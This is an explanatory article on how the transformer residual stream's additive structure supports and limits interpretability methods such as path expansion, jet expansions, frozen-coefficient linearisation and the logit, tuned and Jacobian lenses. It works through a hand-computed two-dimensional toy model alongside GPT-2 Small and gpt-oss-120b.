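# How the Residual Stream Shapes What Interpretability Can Decompose

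## The residual stream and how a transformer writes to it

A language model predicts the next word in a text by scoring every candidate based on the words so far. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) and adds it to a running total, rather than replacing the previous layer's result. Researchers call this total the residual stream. The model computes its prediction from the total after the last layer.

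Interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so no one has a written description of the procedure inside it. Because the residual stream is a sum of separate contributions, analysts can start by listing the contributions and examining each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes this additive flow of information among the properties that make transformers especially suited to such analysis.

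### The parts of a decoder-only transformer

The original transformer had a separate encoder to support translation. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT models, drop the encoder and continue a given text. The two decoder-only examples here are GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, and gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025.

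Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss-120b. The embedding is a table with one vector per token, and a token's vector sets the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each position has its own stream, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 100 streams, and the last one yields the prediction for token 101. The stream's vectors keep the same width throughout the model, which is 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b.

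GPT-2 also adds a second vector at the start, which encodes the token's position in the text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that modern models typically apply positional information inside the attention calculation instead, so their streams start from the token's vector alone.

A series of blocks follows the embedding, each with an attention layer and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, in which the vector has been rescaled by its own size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and then applies learned weights. Many newer models, including gpt-oss, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Early transformers normalised the stream itself after adding each layer's output, whereas normalising before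 each layer changes only the copy.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Heads are the components that move information from one position to another, and each does so in a few steps. For the token at position i, the head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from every position up to and including i. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights a_ij, which are positive and add up to one. The head then takes a "value" vector from each of those positions, averages the values by these weights, and maps the average back to the full width of the stream:

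head's write at position i = Σ_(j ≤ i) a_ij W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the normalised stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are the learned matrices that produce the values and the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to simplify the analysis of what each head contributes to the stream. The weights a_ij, which come from the queries and keys, determine how much the head draws from each position, while W_V and W_O determine what information it moves. In GPT-2 Small, the value vectors have 64 dimensions, so each head can write only to a fixed 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream.

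An MLP layer processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates and passes it through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales that neuron's fixed output vector, and the layer writes the sum of these scaled vectors to the stream. In their course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe the input weights of neurons as pattern detectors: the better the stream matches a neuron's pattern, the more of its output vector the layer writes. In gpt-oss-120b, each block has 128 smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router selects four of them for each token.

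At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the last stream vector into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own direction in this matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that direction with the (normalised) stream. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

### The update and its unrolled sum

Let x_0 be the embedding and let l count the layers, so that each block takes two steps, one for attention and one for the MLP. Every step has the same form:

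x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l)

F_l stands for everything the layer does, including the normalisation of its input. For an attention layer, F_l also takes in the streams at earlier positions. Substituting each step into the next unrolls the recursion:

x_1 = x_0 + F_0(x_0)

x_2 = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1)

x_L = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1) + … + F_(L−1)(x_(L−1))

In any model that normalises only the copies its layers read, the final state is exactly the embedding plus every write. The model is still nonlinear, because each F_l is a nonlinear function of the total so far, and the normalisation before the unembedding complicates the step from the sum to the logits.

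Each attention term is itself a sum of separate writes, one from each head. Software usually stacks the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this gives the same result as cutting the matrix into one slice per head, multiplying each head's output by its own slice, and adding up the products. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the general rule that a block with C heads contributes C + 1 writes, one from each head and one from the MLP.

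GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, according to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). Counting each block's MLP as one more write, that makes 12 × 13 = 156 writes, or 157 terms with the embedding. The gpt-oss-120b model has 36 blocks with 64 heads each, which gives 36 × 65 + 1 = 2,341 terms.

| | GPT-2 Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 | 36 |
| Heads per block | 12 | 64 |
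| Width of the stream | 768 | 2,880 |
| Terms, one per layer plus the embedding | 25 | 73 |
| Terms, with each head separate | 157 | 2,341 |

These counts depend on the unit chosen. They treat the token and position vectors of GPT-2 as one embedding and leave out constant bias vectors. Counting each selected expert in gpt-oss-120b as a separate write raises its total to 2,449. Counting neurons instead of MLP layers in GPT-2 Small, at 3,072 per layer, raises its total from 157 to 37,009. A head's write is also a sum over the positions it attends to, so on a long prompt it can be split into hundreds of smaller pieces. The algebra holds equally well at all of these levels, so it is no basis for choosing one. Researchers have to test empirically which level yields pieces that a person can understand.

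### Where skip connections came from

The addition in the update equation is a skip connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. Computer vision researchers introduced this form of it to make deep networks trainable, without interpretability in mind. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that deeper networks did worse in training than shallower ones, even though the extra layers could have matched the shallower network's performance by passing their input along unchanged. On the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, a plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. Its training error was also higher, which ruled out overfitting as the explanation.

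Their remedy was to have each group of layers learn only the difference between the output it should produce and its input. If a layer should do nothing, training only has to push its weights towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input through several nonlinear steps. Skip connections, which added no parameters, reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% but barely changed the 18-layer network's, which was 27.88%.

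A few months later, the same group asked what the skip route should contain in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). They wrote out the unrolled sum given above and contrasted it with a plain network, where (nonlinearities aside) the final state is a long product of matrices applied to the input. Training sends an error signal backwards through the network, and the sum helps because it lets part of that signal reach every early layer without passing through the weights of the layers in between.

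They then tested alternatives on a 110-layer network with 54 skip connections, using the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. The unmodified skip route gave an error of 6.61%. Halving the signal on every skip route made training fail, and halving both the skip route and the layer's output gave an error of 12.35%. Both did worse because 54 halvings leave less than one part in 10^16 of the original signal on the direct route. Learned gates and learned matrices on the skip route also did worse than plain addition, even though some of them could have reproduced it exactly. He and colleagues concluded that the networks were limited by optimisation, not by what they could represent. They also moved normalisation and the nonlinear function off the skip route and in front of the layers. GPT-2 and gpt-oss place normalisation the same way.

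### The stream as a shared channel

The sum was in print five years before interpretability researchers built on it. Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, credited the design to this earlier work and to the still older highway networks and LSTMs, but they treated the stream as the main object and the layers as attachments to it. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream by projecting it onto certain directions, and writes to it by adding its output. The engineering account instead treats the layers as the main path and the skip connection as a detour around each of them.

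A block can read what a much earlier block wrote without help from those in between. A write from block 2 is still in the total at block 20 unless some component has cancelled it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues describe the link between two layers as a "virtual weight", the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix, which measures how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. Two pairs of components can use the same stream without interfering if they keep to separate subspaces, or sets of directions. Elhage and colleagues also found some sign of cancellation. Certain MLP neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, which would remove from the stream what the neuron had detected.

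Most of the detailed analysis behind this account concerned tiny models, with at most two layers and no MLPs. Later work found the same sort of communication between layers in language models with standard architectures. *Talking Heads* traced a mechanism that two such models use to suppress particular items in a prompt, and found that earlier layers write into very low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read from. One of these subspaces in GPT-2 had three dimensions.

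The individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. An analyst who wants to know what a write contains therefore has to find out which directions later components read, and looking at a single coordinate is unlikely to help.

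### A toy model with two dimensions

The later arguments are easier to check with a model small enough to work out by hand. Its stream has two dimensions and its vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The unembedding reads A's logit from the first coordinate and B's from the second. These reading directions align with the coordinates for convenience; in a real model they could point anywhere. The model has one block, with one attention head and a single-neuron MLP, and for now it has no normalisation.

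On the prompt in question, the embedding of the last token is (1, 0). The head attends to an earlier token and writes (0, 4), which brings the stream to (1, 4). The MLP then writes

(max(0, x1 + x2 − 3), 0)

where x1 and x2 are the coordinates it reads. Since 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, the write is (2, 0).

| Component | Write | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Attention head | (0, 4) | (1, 4) |
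| MLP | (2, 0) | (3, 4) |

The final state is (3, 4), so the logits are 3 for A and 4 for B. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 27% and 73%, so the model predicts B. The three writes add up exactly to the final state, just as GPT-2's 157 terms do.

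## Why a sum of layer outputs is not a linear model

In the toy model, A's logit of 3 consists of 1 from the embedding and 2 from the MLP. The attention head writes only to the second coordinate, so its own term in A's logit is zero. But if the head wrote nothing, the MLP would read (1, 0) instead of (1, 4), its neuron would compute 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, the ReLU would turn that into zero, and A's logit would fall from 3 to 1. Two of the three points in A's logit therefore depend on the head, even though its own term is zero.

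The stream is additive because its final state is the sum of the writes. A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs and f(cx) = cf(x) for every number c, so its response to a combination of inputs follows from its response to each input alone. The toy model, GPT-2 and gpt-oss all have additive streams, but none of them is linear.

### From a sum to an explanation

The case for taking a transformer apart by component often runs like this:

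1. The final state of the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the writes.
2. The unembedding is linear, so the logits of a sum are the sum of the logits.
3. Each logit therefore splits into one term per component.
4. Analysts can therefore understand the model one component at a time.

The final state is exactly the sum of the writes to the residual stream, and the unembedding is a linear map. However, most models normalise the final state before applying the unembedding. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that the divisor depends on all the writes together, so changing one write rescales the others. If the analyst holds the divisor at its measured value, the logit splits exactly into one contribution per write for that prompt.

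The last step does not follow. The split records what each component wrote on one prompt, but not why it wrote that or what it would write if something earlier changed. Suppose the toy model's head writes (0, 2) instead of (0, 4). Subtracting the difference from the final state gives (3, 2), which would make the model predict A. But the MLP now reads (1, 2) and writes nothing, so the final state is (1, 2) and the model still predicts B.

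Researchers therefore measure a write's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is the change it causes in the output when later components are held fixed. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes through those components. The head's direct effect on A's logit is 0, and its total effect is 2.

### Two models that split completely

If every layer were just a matrix, so that F_l(x) = A_l x, the whole computation would multiply out. For two layers:

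x_2 = x_0 + A_0 x_0 + A_1 x_0 + A_1 A_0 x_0

With single numbers in place of matrices, an input of 1 and two layers that multiply by 2 and by 3, each adding its result to its input, give 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Each term corresponds to a path from input to output that either passes through or skips each layer, so a network with L layers has 2^L paths. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this linear case, where each path is a linear map and the paths add up to the network's output on every input. Even here, the number of paths is a practical obstacle. A linear network with the 24 layers of GPT-2 Small would have about 16.8 million paths, and one with the 72 layers of gpt-oss-120b would have about 4.7 × 10^21.

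A transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs comes close to this ideal. Elhage and colleagues left out normalisation and multiplied the model out in the same way, a technique they call path expansion. With t_j standing for the token at position j, W_E for the embedding and W_U for the unembedding, the result is

logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_(j ≤ i) a^h_ij W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

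where h runs over the heads. The first term is the direct path, from the current token straight to the logits. It can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The remaining terms belong to the heads, and each head involves two separate matrices:

- The OV (output-value) circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, gives the effect on every logit of attending to a given token.
- The QK (query-key) circuit, W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E, gives the score with which one token attends to another, before the softmax.

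Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining the model running twice. The first run records the attention weights a_ij. The second run uses the recorded weights instead of computing new ones, and its logits are a linear function of the tokens. The recorded weights are an example of frozen coefficients, which are multipliers that depend on the input but that the analyst holds at their measured values. Freezing loses little information in this model, because the QK circuit accounts for the weights separately and also works directly from the tokens. The only remaining obstacle to explaining the model is the size of the circuits, each of which is a table of 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

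The two tables also explain some of the model's errors. A head that attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" can raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But separate matrices determine where the head attends and how it affects the logits, so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind.

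With a second attention layer, freezing the attention weights still gives an exact sum, but the sum leaves out an important part of the computation. It gains terms for information that passes through two heads in succession, yet removing those terms made little difference to performance in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed. The important interaction between layers was the effect of first-layer heads on where second-layer heads attend. The model contained induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. An induction head can find the right position because a first-layer head has marked each position with the token before it. A sum with frozen attention weights attributes the copied token to the induction head and omits the first-layer head's role in making the match possible. It omits the role of the toy's attention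 head for the same reason. Models in practical use also have MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and cannot be multiplied out into a sum like this.

### Linear with respect to what?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", and others have used the phrase to justify particular methods. The computer scientist John Hewitt objects to this in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, where he asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in.

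If the layer outputs are the columns of a matrix H, the current state is H times a vector of ones, so it is linear in those outputs. Hewitt accepts this and asks what it allows an analyst to do. A common experiment adds a vector v to the stream at some layer, to steer the model's behaviour or to test what v represents. If the linearity were useful, the later state would be the original H times the vector of ones, plus v or some simple function of v. But every layer after the intervention reads a different input and writes a different output, so most of H changes too. Hewitt attributes this mainly to the nonlinear functions in the MLPs and to normalisation, and adds that attention also draws on other positions.

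The toy model behaves this way even if its head's output stays fixed at (0, 4). Adding (1, 0) to the embedding raises A's logit by 2, because the MLP also responds. Adding (−3, 0) lowers the logit by 5 rather than 6, because the neuron switches off partway through the decrease.

Hewitt then argues that this sort of linearity does not depend on skip connections. In a plain network, where each layer replaces the previous result, the current state is also a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with weight one on the latest and zero on the rest. If being such a sum were enough to make a transformer deeply linear, every neural network would be deeply linear.

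The stream is not linear in the other candidates either. It is not linear in its value one layer earlier, because an MLP and a normalisation come between the two. The MLP is nonlinear even though its first step is a matrix multiplication. Hewitt also argues that what an MLP adds to the stream is not a linear combination of its neurons' output vectors, because a normalisation follows. That is true only of models that normalise a layer's output. GPT-2 and gpt-oss normalise only the input, but the activations that scale those vectors are still nonlinear functions of the stream, so the main objection still applies.

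Hewitt does not deny that methods based on addition often work. Training may favour functions that use the additive flow because skip connections make them easy to learn. But the transformer's design does not guarantee this, so experiments on trained models have to establish it case by case. Hewitt asks researchers to stop citing the design as a reason to trust a method.

### What a skip connection does provide

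The final state of a plain network or a transformer can be written as a weighted sum of layer outputs, but the weights differ. In a plain network, every layer but the last has a weight of zero, so its output affects the final state only through later layers. In a transformer, every layer has a weight of one, so its output is also added directly to the final state, and no later layer alters that contribution. An analyst can therefore calculate the direct effect of a layer's output from that output and the unembedding.

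Skip connections also force all the layers to share one vector space. In a plain network, you could rotate the output of layer 3 and undo the rotation in the weights of layer 4 without changing the network's behavior, so you have no reason to expect a direction at layer 3 to mean anything at layer 10. In a residual network, you would have to rotate the whole stream. Writing to a direction that the unembedding maps to "Paris" therefore has the same direct effect whether block 2 or block 20 does it, although later components may respond differently to the two writes.

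Experiments on image networks suggest that the direct route matters in practice. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from trained networks without retraining them. Deleting any layer from a plain 15-layer VGG-type network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from a 54-block residual network usually made no noticeable difference, unless the block was one of the few that change the image's resolution. Removing more blocks, or shuffling their order, raised the error gradually.

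"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" describes a network of n blocks as a collection of 2^n paths, one for each choice of which blocks to pass through, and compares it to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. The comparison is loose because the paths' contributions do not simply add. In a two-block network with input y_0, the second block writes f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)), which does not separate into f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0)) unless f_2 is linear. So the paths can be drawn in a diagram, but the output is not the sum of what each would produce on its own. The paper's deletion experiments show that accuracy survives the loss of a block, but not that the other blocks compute the same thing without it.

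Language models can look almost linear from one layer to the next for a similar reason. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted linear maps between the states at successive layers of decoder-only models and obtained a similarity score of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The score fell when they removed the skip connection's contribution and measured only what the layers had added. Layer outputs are small compared with the stream, so most of each state is a copy of the one before. The high score is evidence that the skip connection carries most of the state forward, but it is weak evidence about whether the layers themselves are linear.

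The interactions between layers can be written as a series. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every layer's output by a number λ and expand the final state for small λ:

x_L = x_0 + λ Σ_i F_i(x_0) + λ² Σ_(i<j) F'_j(x_0) F_i(x_0) + …

The first sum treats each layer as if it read the embedding directly. The second has a term for every pair of layers, in which F'_j, the derivative of the later layer, gives that layer's response to what the earlier layer wrote. A model with 72 layers has 72 terms of the first kind and 2,556 of the second, and higher orders have even more. Dherin and Munn use this growth in the number of terms to explain why deep networks have needed normalisation to keep their outputs from exploding.

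Standard transformers have no small λ, so the first few terms may miss a great deal. At the toy model's embedding, (1, 0), the neuron is off and all its derivatives are zero, so the series gives a final state of (1, 4) however many terms it includes. But the true final state is (3, 4).

### Jet expansions

A series around the embedding fails in the toy example because the embedding is a poor base point for approximating the MLP. Chen and colleagues allow several base points at once. They use jets, which are Taylor polynomials treated as operations on functions. The order-k jet of a function f at a base point b estimates f elsewhere from its value and first k derivatives at b. At order zero it uses only the value, and at order one it adds the slope.

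Their simplest example has two blocks. Let e be the embedding and u = F_0(e) the first block's write. The second block writes F_1(e + u), which mixes the two. Choose weights w_1 and w_2 that are not negative and add up to one. Then, trivially,

F_1(e + u) = w_1 F_1(e + u) + w_2 F_1(e + u)

We now replace the first copy of F_1(e + u) with its estimate from base point e, and the second with its estimate from base point u. This splits the second block's write into a part centred on the embedding and a part centred on the first block's write. The final state then has four pieces: e, u and the two new parts. Applying the same method to the final normalisation and unembedding, with the four pieces as base points, produces four paths from input to output. One skips both blocks, two pass through a single block, and one passes through both, as in the linear network. The estimation errors go into a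 remainder, so the paths plus the remainder always equal the model's output.

In the toy's MLP, the remainder depends on how the two estimates are weighted. The first-order estimate of the MLP's write from the embedding (1, 0), where the neuron is off, is 0. The estimate from the head's write (0, 4) is 1 for the value there plus 1 for the step to (1, 4), which gives the correct answer, 2. Putting all the weight on the second estimate therefore leaves no remainder, while weighting the two equally gives an estimate of 1 and a remainder of 1. Higher-order terms do not reduce that remainder, because a ReLU has no curvature on either side of its threshold.

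Chen and colleagues state that the remainder need not vanish as the order rises, and that jet expansions rewrite a computation rather than approximate it. They also prove that networks whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU have exact first-order expansions for suitable weights. Their worked example has no threshold like the toy's 3. With that threshold, if the head writes (0, 2.5), neither the head's output nor the embedding is enough on its own to switch the neuron on, so both estimates are zero, yet the MLP writes 0.5. No choice of weights on these two base points recovers the 0.5, because the neuron switches on only when the two are added together.

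The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate stream vector, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Chen and colleagues also use the framework to show that this is the zeroth-order jet with the intermediate vector as its only base point. It includes only the value at that point and leaves out everything the later layers add.

In tests on GPT-2 models and GPT-Neo 2.7B, the expanded logits had average cosine similarities between 0.85 and 1 with the real logits over 100 sentences. For GPT-Neo, first-order expansions matched the output better than the logit lens. Cosine similarity compares the pattern of the logits but ignores their size. A close match to the total logits also does not show that the contribution assigned to each path is correct.

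A path can be informative even when the remainder is large. Chen and colleagues evaluated short paths over the whole vocabulary to produce a table of word pairs that a model favours, without running the model on any text. They compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which had been trained on human feedback. The share of toxic pairs barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377, although the score on the toxicity benchmark ToxiGen fell from 21.25 to 0. They concluded that the training had hidden the toxic associations rather than removed them. The table leaves out nearly everything the model does with context, so on its own it shows only that these short paths barely changed. Stronger support for the conclusion comes from prompts designed to provoke toxic text, where the two models scored 88% and 84% at the hardest level.

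### Frozen coefficients and one-prompt linearity

Jets leave a remainder because they predict a layer's output from a point other than its actual input. Freezing coefficients avoids the remainder by not predicting the output at all. This method writes each nonlinear operation as A(x) · x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input x, and then holds A(x) at its measured value.

Swish, an activation function in many current models, has this form: it multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the multiplier is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. With the multiplier frozen, Swish becomes multiplication by 0.88. RMSNorm becomes division by a constant, and attention becomes an average with constant weights. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this to entire models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Once every multiplier is frozen,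 the model's output vector (before the unembedding) is exactly

y = Σ_i J_i x_i

with one matrix J_i for the embedding x_i of each token in the prompt. Golden computes the matrices by automatic differentiation, telling the software to treat the multipliers as constants, and calls the result the detached Jacobian. An ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of true derivatives, does not reproduce the output. For Swish at 2 the true slope is 1.09, and 1.09 × 2 is 2.18, not 1.76. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10^−13 for models up to Qwen 3 14B, which is rounding error.

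The word "locally" in the original title is too strong. A local approximation usually matches a function's value and slope at a point, so it stays roughly correct nearby. The frozen map matches the value but generally not the slope. At x = −2, multiplying by 0.88 gives −1.76, whereas Swish gives −0.24. Golden notes that the matrices become extremely different a short distance from the input, and the revised version calls the model "pointwise" linear and recomputes the matrices for every prompt. In the toy model, freezing the neuron in its "on" state turns the MLP's write into (x1 + x2 − 3, 0). This is correct on the original prompt, but without the head's write it gives A a logit of −1 instead of the true value of 1.

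Exactness is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because many matrices can map any given nonzero input vector to a given output vector. The MLPs in Llama 3 multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Golden freezes one and lets the other vary. A different choice would give a different matrix but the same output, so what an analyst reads from the matrix depends partly on that choice.

Golden finds recognisable content in the matrices. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect, and translating them into tokens gives words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". Results were mixed when Golden took the matrix from an intermediate layer for a phrase about the Golden Gate and blended its output into other texts. Asked to continue a sentence about visiting Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about planning to hike "the Bright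 Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. The matrix evidently transferred the concept, but with only three published examples, one per model, it is hard to say how reliably.

Researchers who trace circuits, the chains of components or features behind a particular output, routinely freeze coefficients. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) replaces MLPs with trained substitutes and freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors. Direct effects between features are then exact, but the method misses any effect a feature has on where the model attends. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same in an image generator and obtains an exact sum for the input to one feature, at one position and one generation step. Neither sum predicts what happens after an intervention, when the attention weights and divisors can change again. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook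 treatment of deep learning theory, recommends treating large scores from linearised models as a shortlist of candidates, then altering or removing each one in the real model to see whether the output changes.

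## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

Because the residual stream has the same width at every depth, an analyst can put an intermediate total through the model's final steps and see which words come out. Researchers call such a method a lens. A lens reads the whole stream at one point, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how to divide up the writes. But it needs a single running total, which a model with several parallel streams does not have. Below, as in most studies of lenses, each block counts as one layer.

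### The logit lens

The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's final steps unchanged:

logit lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U norm(x_l))

Here x_l is the stream after layer l, norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. In the toy model, the logits at any point are the two numbers in the stream.

| Point in the toy model | Stream | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
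| After the embedding | (1, 0) | 73% | 27% |
| After the attention head | (1, 4) | 5% | 95% |
| After the MLP | (3, 4) | 27% | 73% |

The head changes the top candidate from A to B, and the MLP then makes B less certain by raising A. Only the last row is the model's actual prediction.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) credit the logit lens to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. In 2020, nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's intermediate readings converge fairly steadily on its final answer. Early layers often give nonsense or a crude guess, and later layers give better ones. In a passage about GPT-3, for example, middle layers of the largest GPT-2 model completed "aut" as "autoreceptor" before later layers produced "autoregressive". Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as setting every later write to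 zero, which is why it is also the zeroth-order term of a jet expansion.

### Drift across depth

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth. Skip connections encourage this, because any block that writes along a word's unembedding direction has the same direct effect, whatever its depth. If a block stored the same information along a different direction, a later layer would have to translate it. Training also commonly penalises large weights, which favours many small changes to the stream over a few large ones.

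Despite both pressures, a middle layer can write along a direction that the unembedding barely reads, and a later layer can convert the result into a word. A direction can also have a second effect through a later layer. For example, the logit lens counts the toy head's write only towards B, although the write also raises A through the MLP.

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens fails badly in some models. It gave no plausible predictions for most of the depth of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token rather than a possible next token. It was also biased, giving some tokens more probability than the final layer did when averaged over a large body of text. This bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160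 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

The researchers then compared the stream across layers in the larger Pythia model using covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates of a vector vary together. The matrices for two layers were less alike the more layers lay between them. A few coordinates with very large values, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison at first, but the gradual drift remained after the researchers removed them. The overall distribution of the stream therefore changes with depth, though this comparison does not measure how far the direction for any particular word has moved.

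### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to train a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l x_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l translates the directions used at layer l into those used at the final layer. The constant vector b_l represents the average of what later layers will write to the stream, which the logit lens sets to zero. Together they form an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector. Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, not the model's weights, to bring the lens's output distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution on the same text.

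The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and with much less bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too. The directions in the stream that most affected the tuned lens when removed also tended to have a large effect on the model's output, so the lens was using some of the same information as the model.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer, and early layers may contain enough clues to guess that answer before the model has computed it. The lens would then show what later layers will do instead of what the stream currently holds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was "Mars",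 the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its list of predictions.

In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix A_l was almost the identity, so it barely changed the vectors it was applied to. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in those layers came from the bias b_l, which is the same for every prompt. Its better scores there were therefore no evidence that it extracted more information from the residual stream.

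### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published their alternative, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. It also applies one matrix per layer, but they calculate the matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it to match the output. For layer l, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a prompt and pick a position t.
2. Calculate how a very small change in the stream at layer l and position t would change the final stream at position t and at each later position t'. For each pair of positions, the answer is a Jacobian.
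3. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions in the prompt, and then over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.

In symbols,

J_l = average of ∂x_(final, t') / ∂x_(l, t) over t, t' ≥ t and prompts

Jacobian lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l x_l))

The output is a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average over many contexts. Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each word has a direction at each layer, the corresponding row of W_U J_l.

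The averaging is meant to keep only the general effect of a direction, which a single prompt's Jacobian would mix with the direction's use in that prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that the published code departs slightly from the formula by summing the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and by skipping the first 16 positions of each prompt, where the stream has unusual statistics. The final normalisation removes any difference in overall scale.

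Fitting the lens takes one backward pass for each dimension of the stream, so GPT-2 Small needs 768 passes per prompt. After that, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication. Researchers can download fitted lenses for many open models, but each lens is specific to the model it was fitted on. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used published lenses for Qwen and Llama models but refitted the one for Gemma because the published lens had been fitted on the model before instruction training.

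### Why a derivative differs from a regression

The tuned lens is a kind of regression that estimates the most likely final output from the residual stream at a given layer. Its estimate includes whatever later layers usually compute from such a state, along with anything that merely tends to occur in the same texts. A derivative instead measures how the output would change if the stream contained slightly more of some direction. Because a very small change seldom switches a neuron on or off or redirects a head's attention, the derivative leaves out much of the processing that a large change would trigger and stays closer to what the stream already contains.

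In the toy model, suppose the stream after the head is (1, 0) in nine out of ten prompts and (1, 4) in the tenth. The final states are (1, 0) and (3, 4). An affine map that adds half of the second coordinate to the first reproduces both exactly, so a tuned lens can give A its final logit of 3 on the tenth prompt before the MLP writes to the stream.

For the Jacobian lens, the MLP's neuron is off in nine prompts, where a small change passes through unaltered. In the tenth prompt the neuron is on, and a small increase in either coordinate also raises A by the same amount. The average is

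J = [1.1  0.1; 0  1]

with a semicolon between rows, and J applied to (1, 4) gives (1.5, 4).

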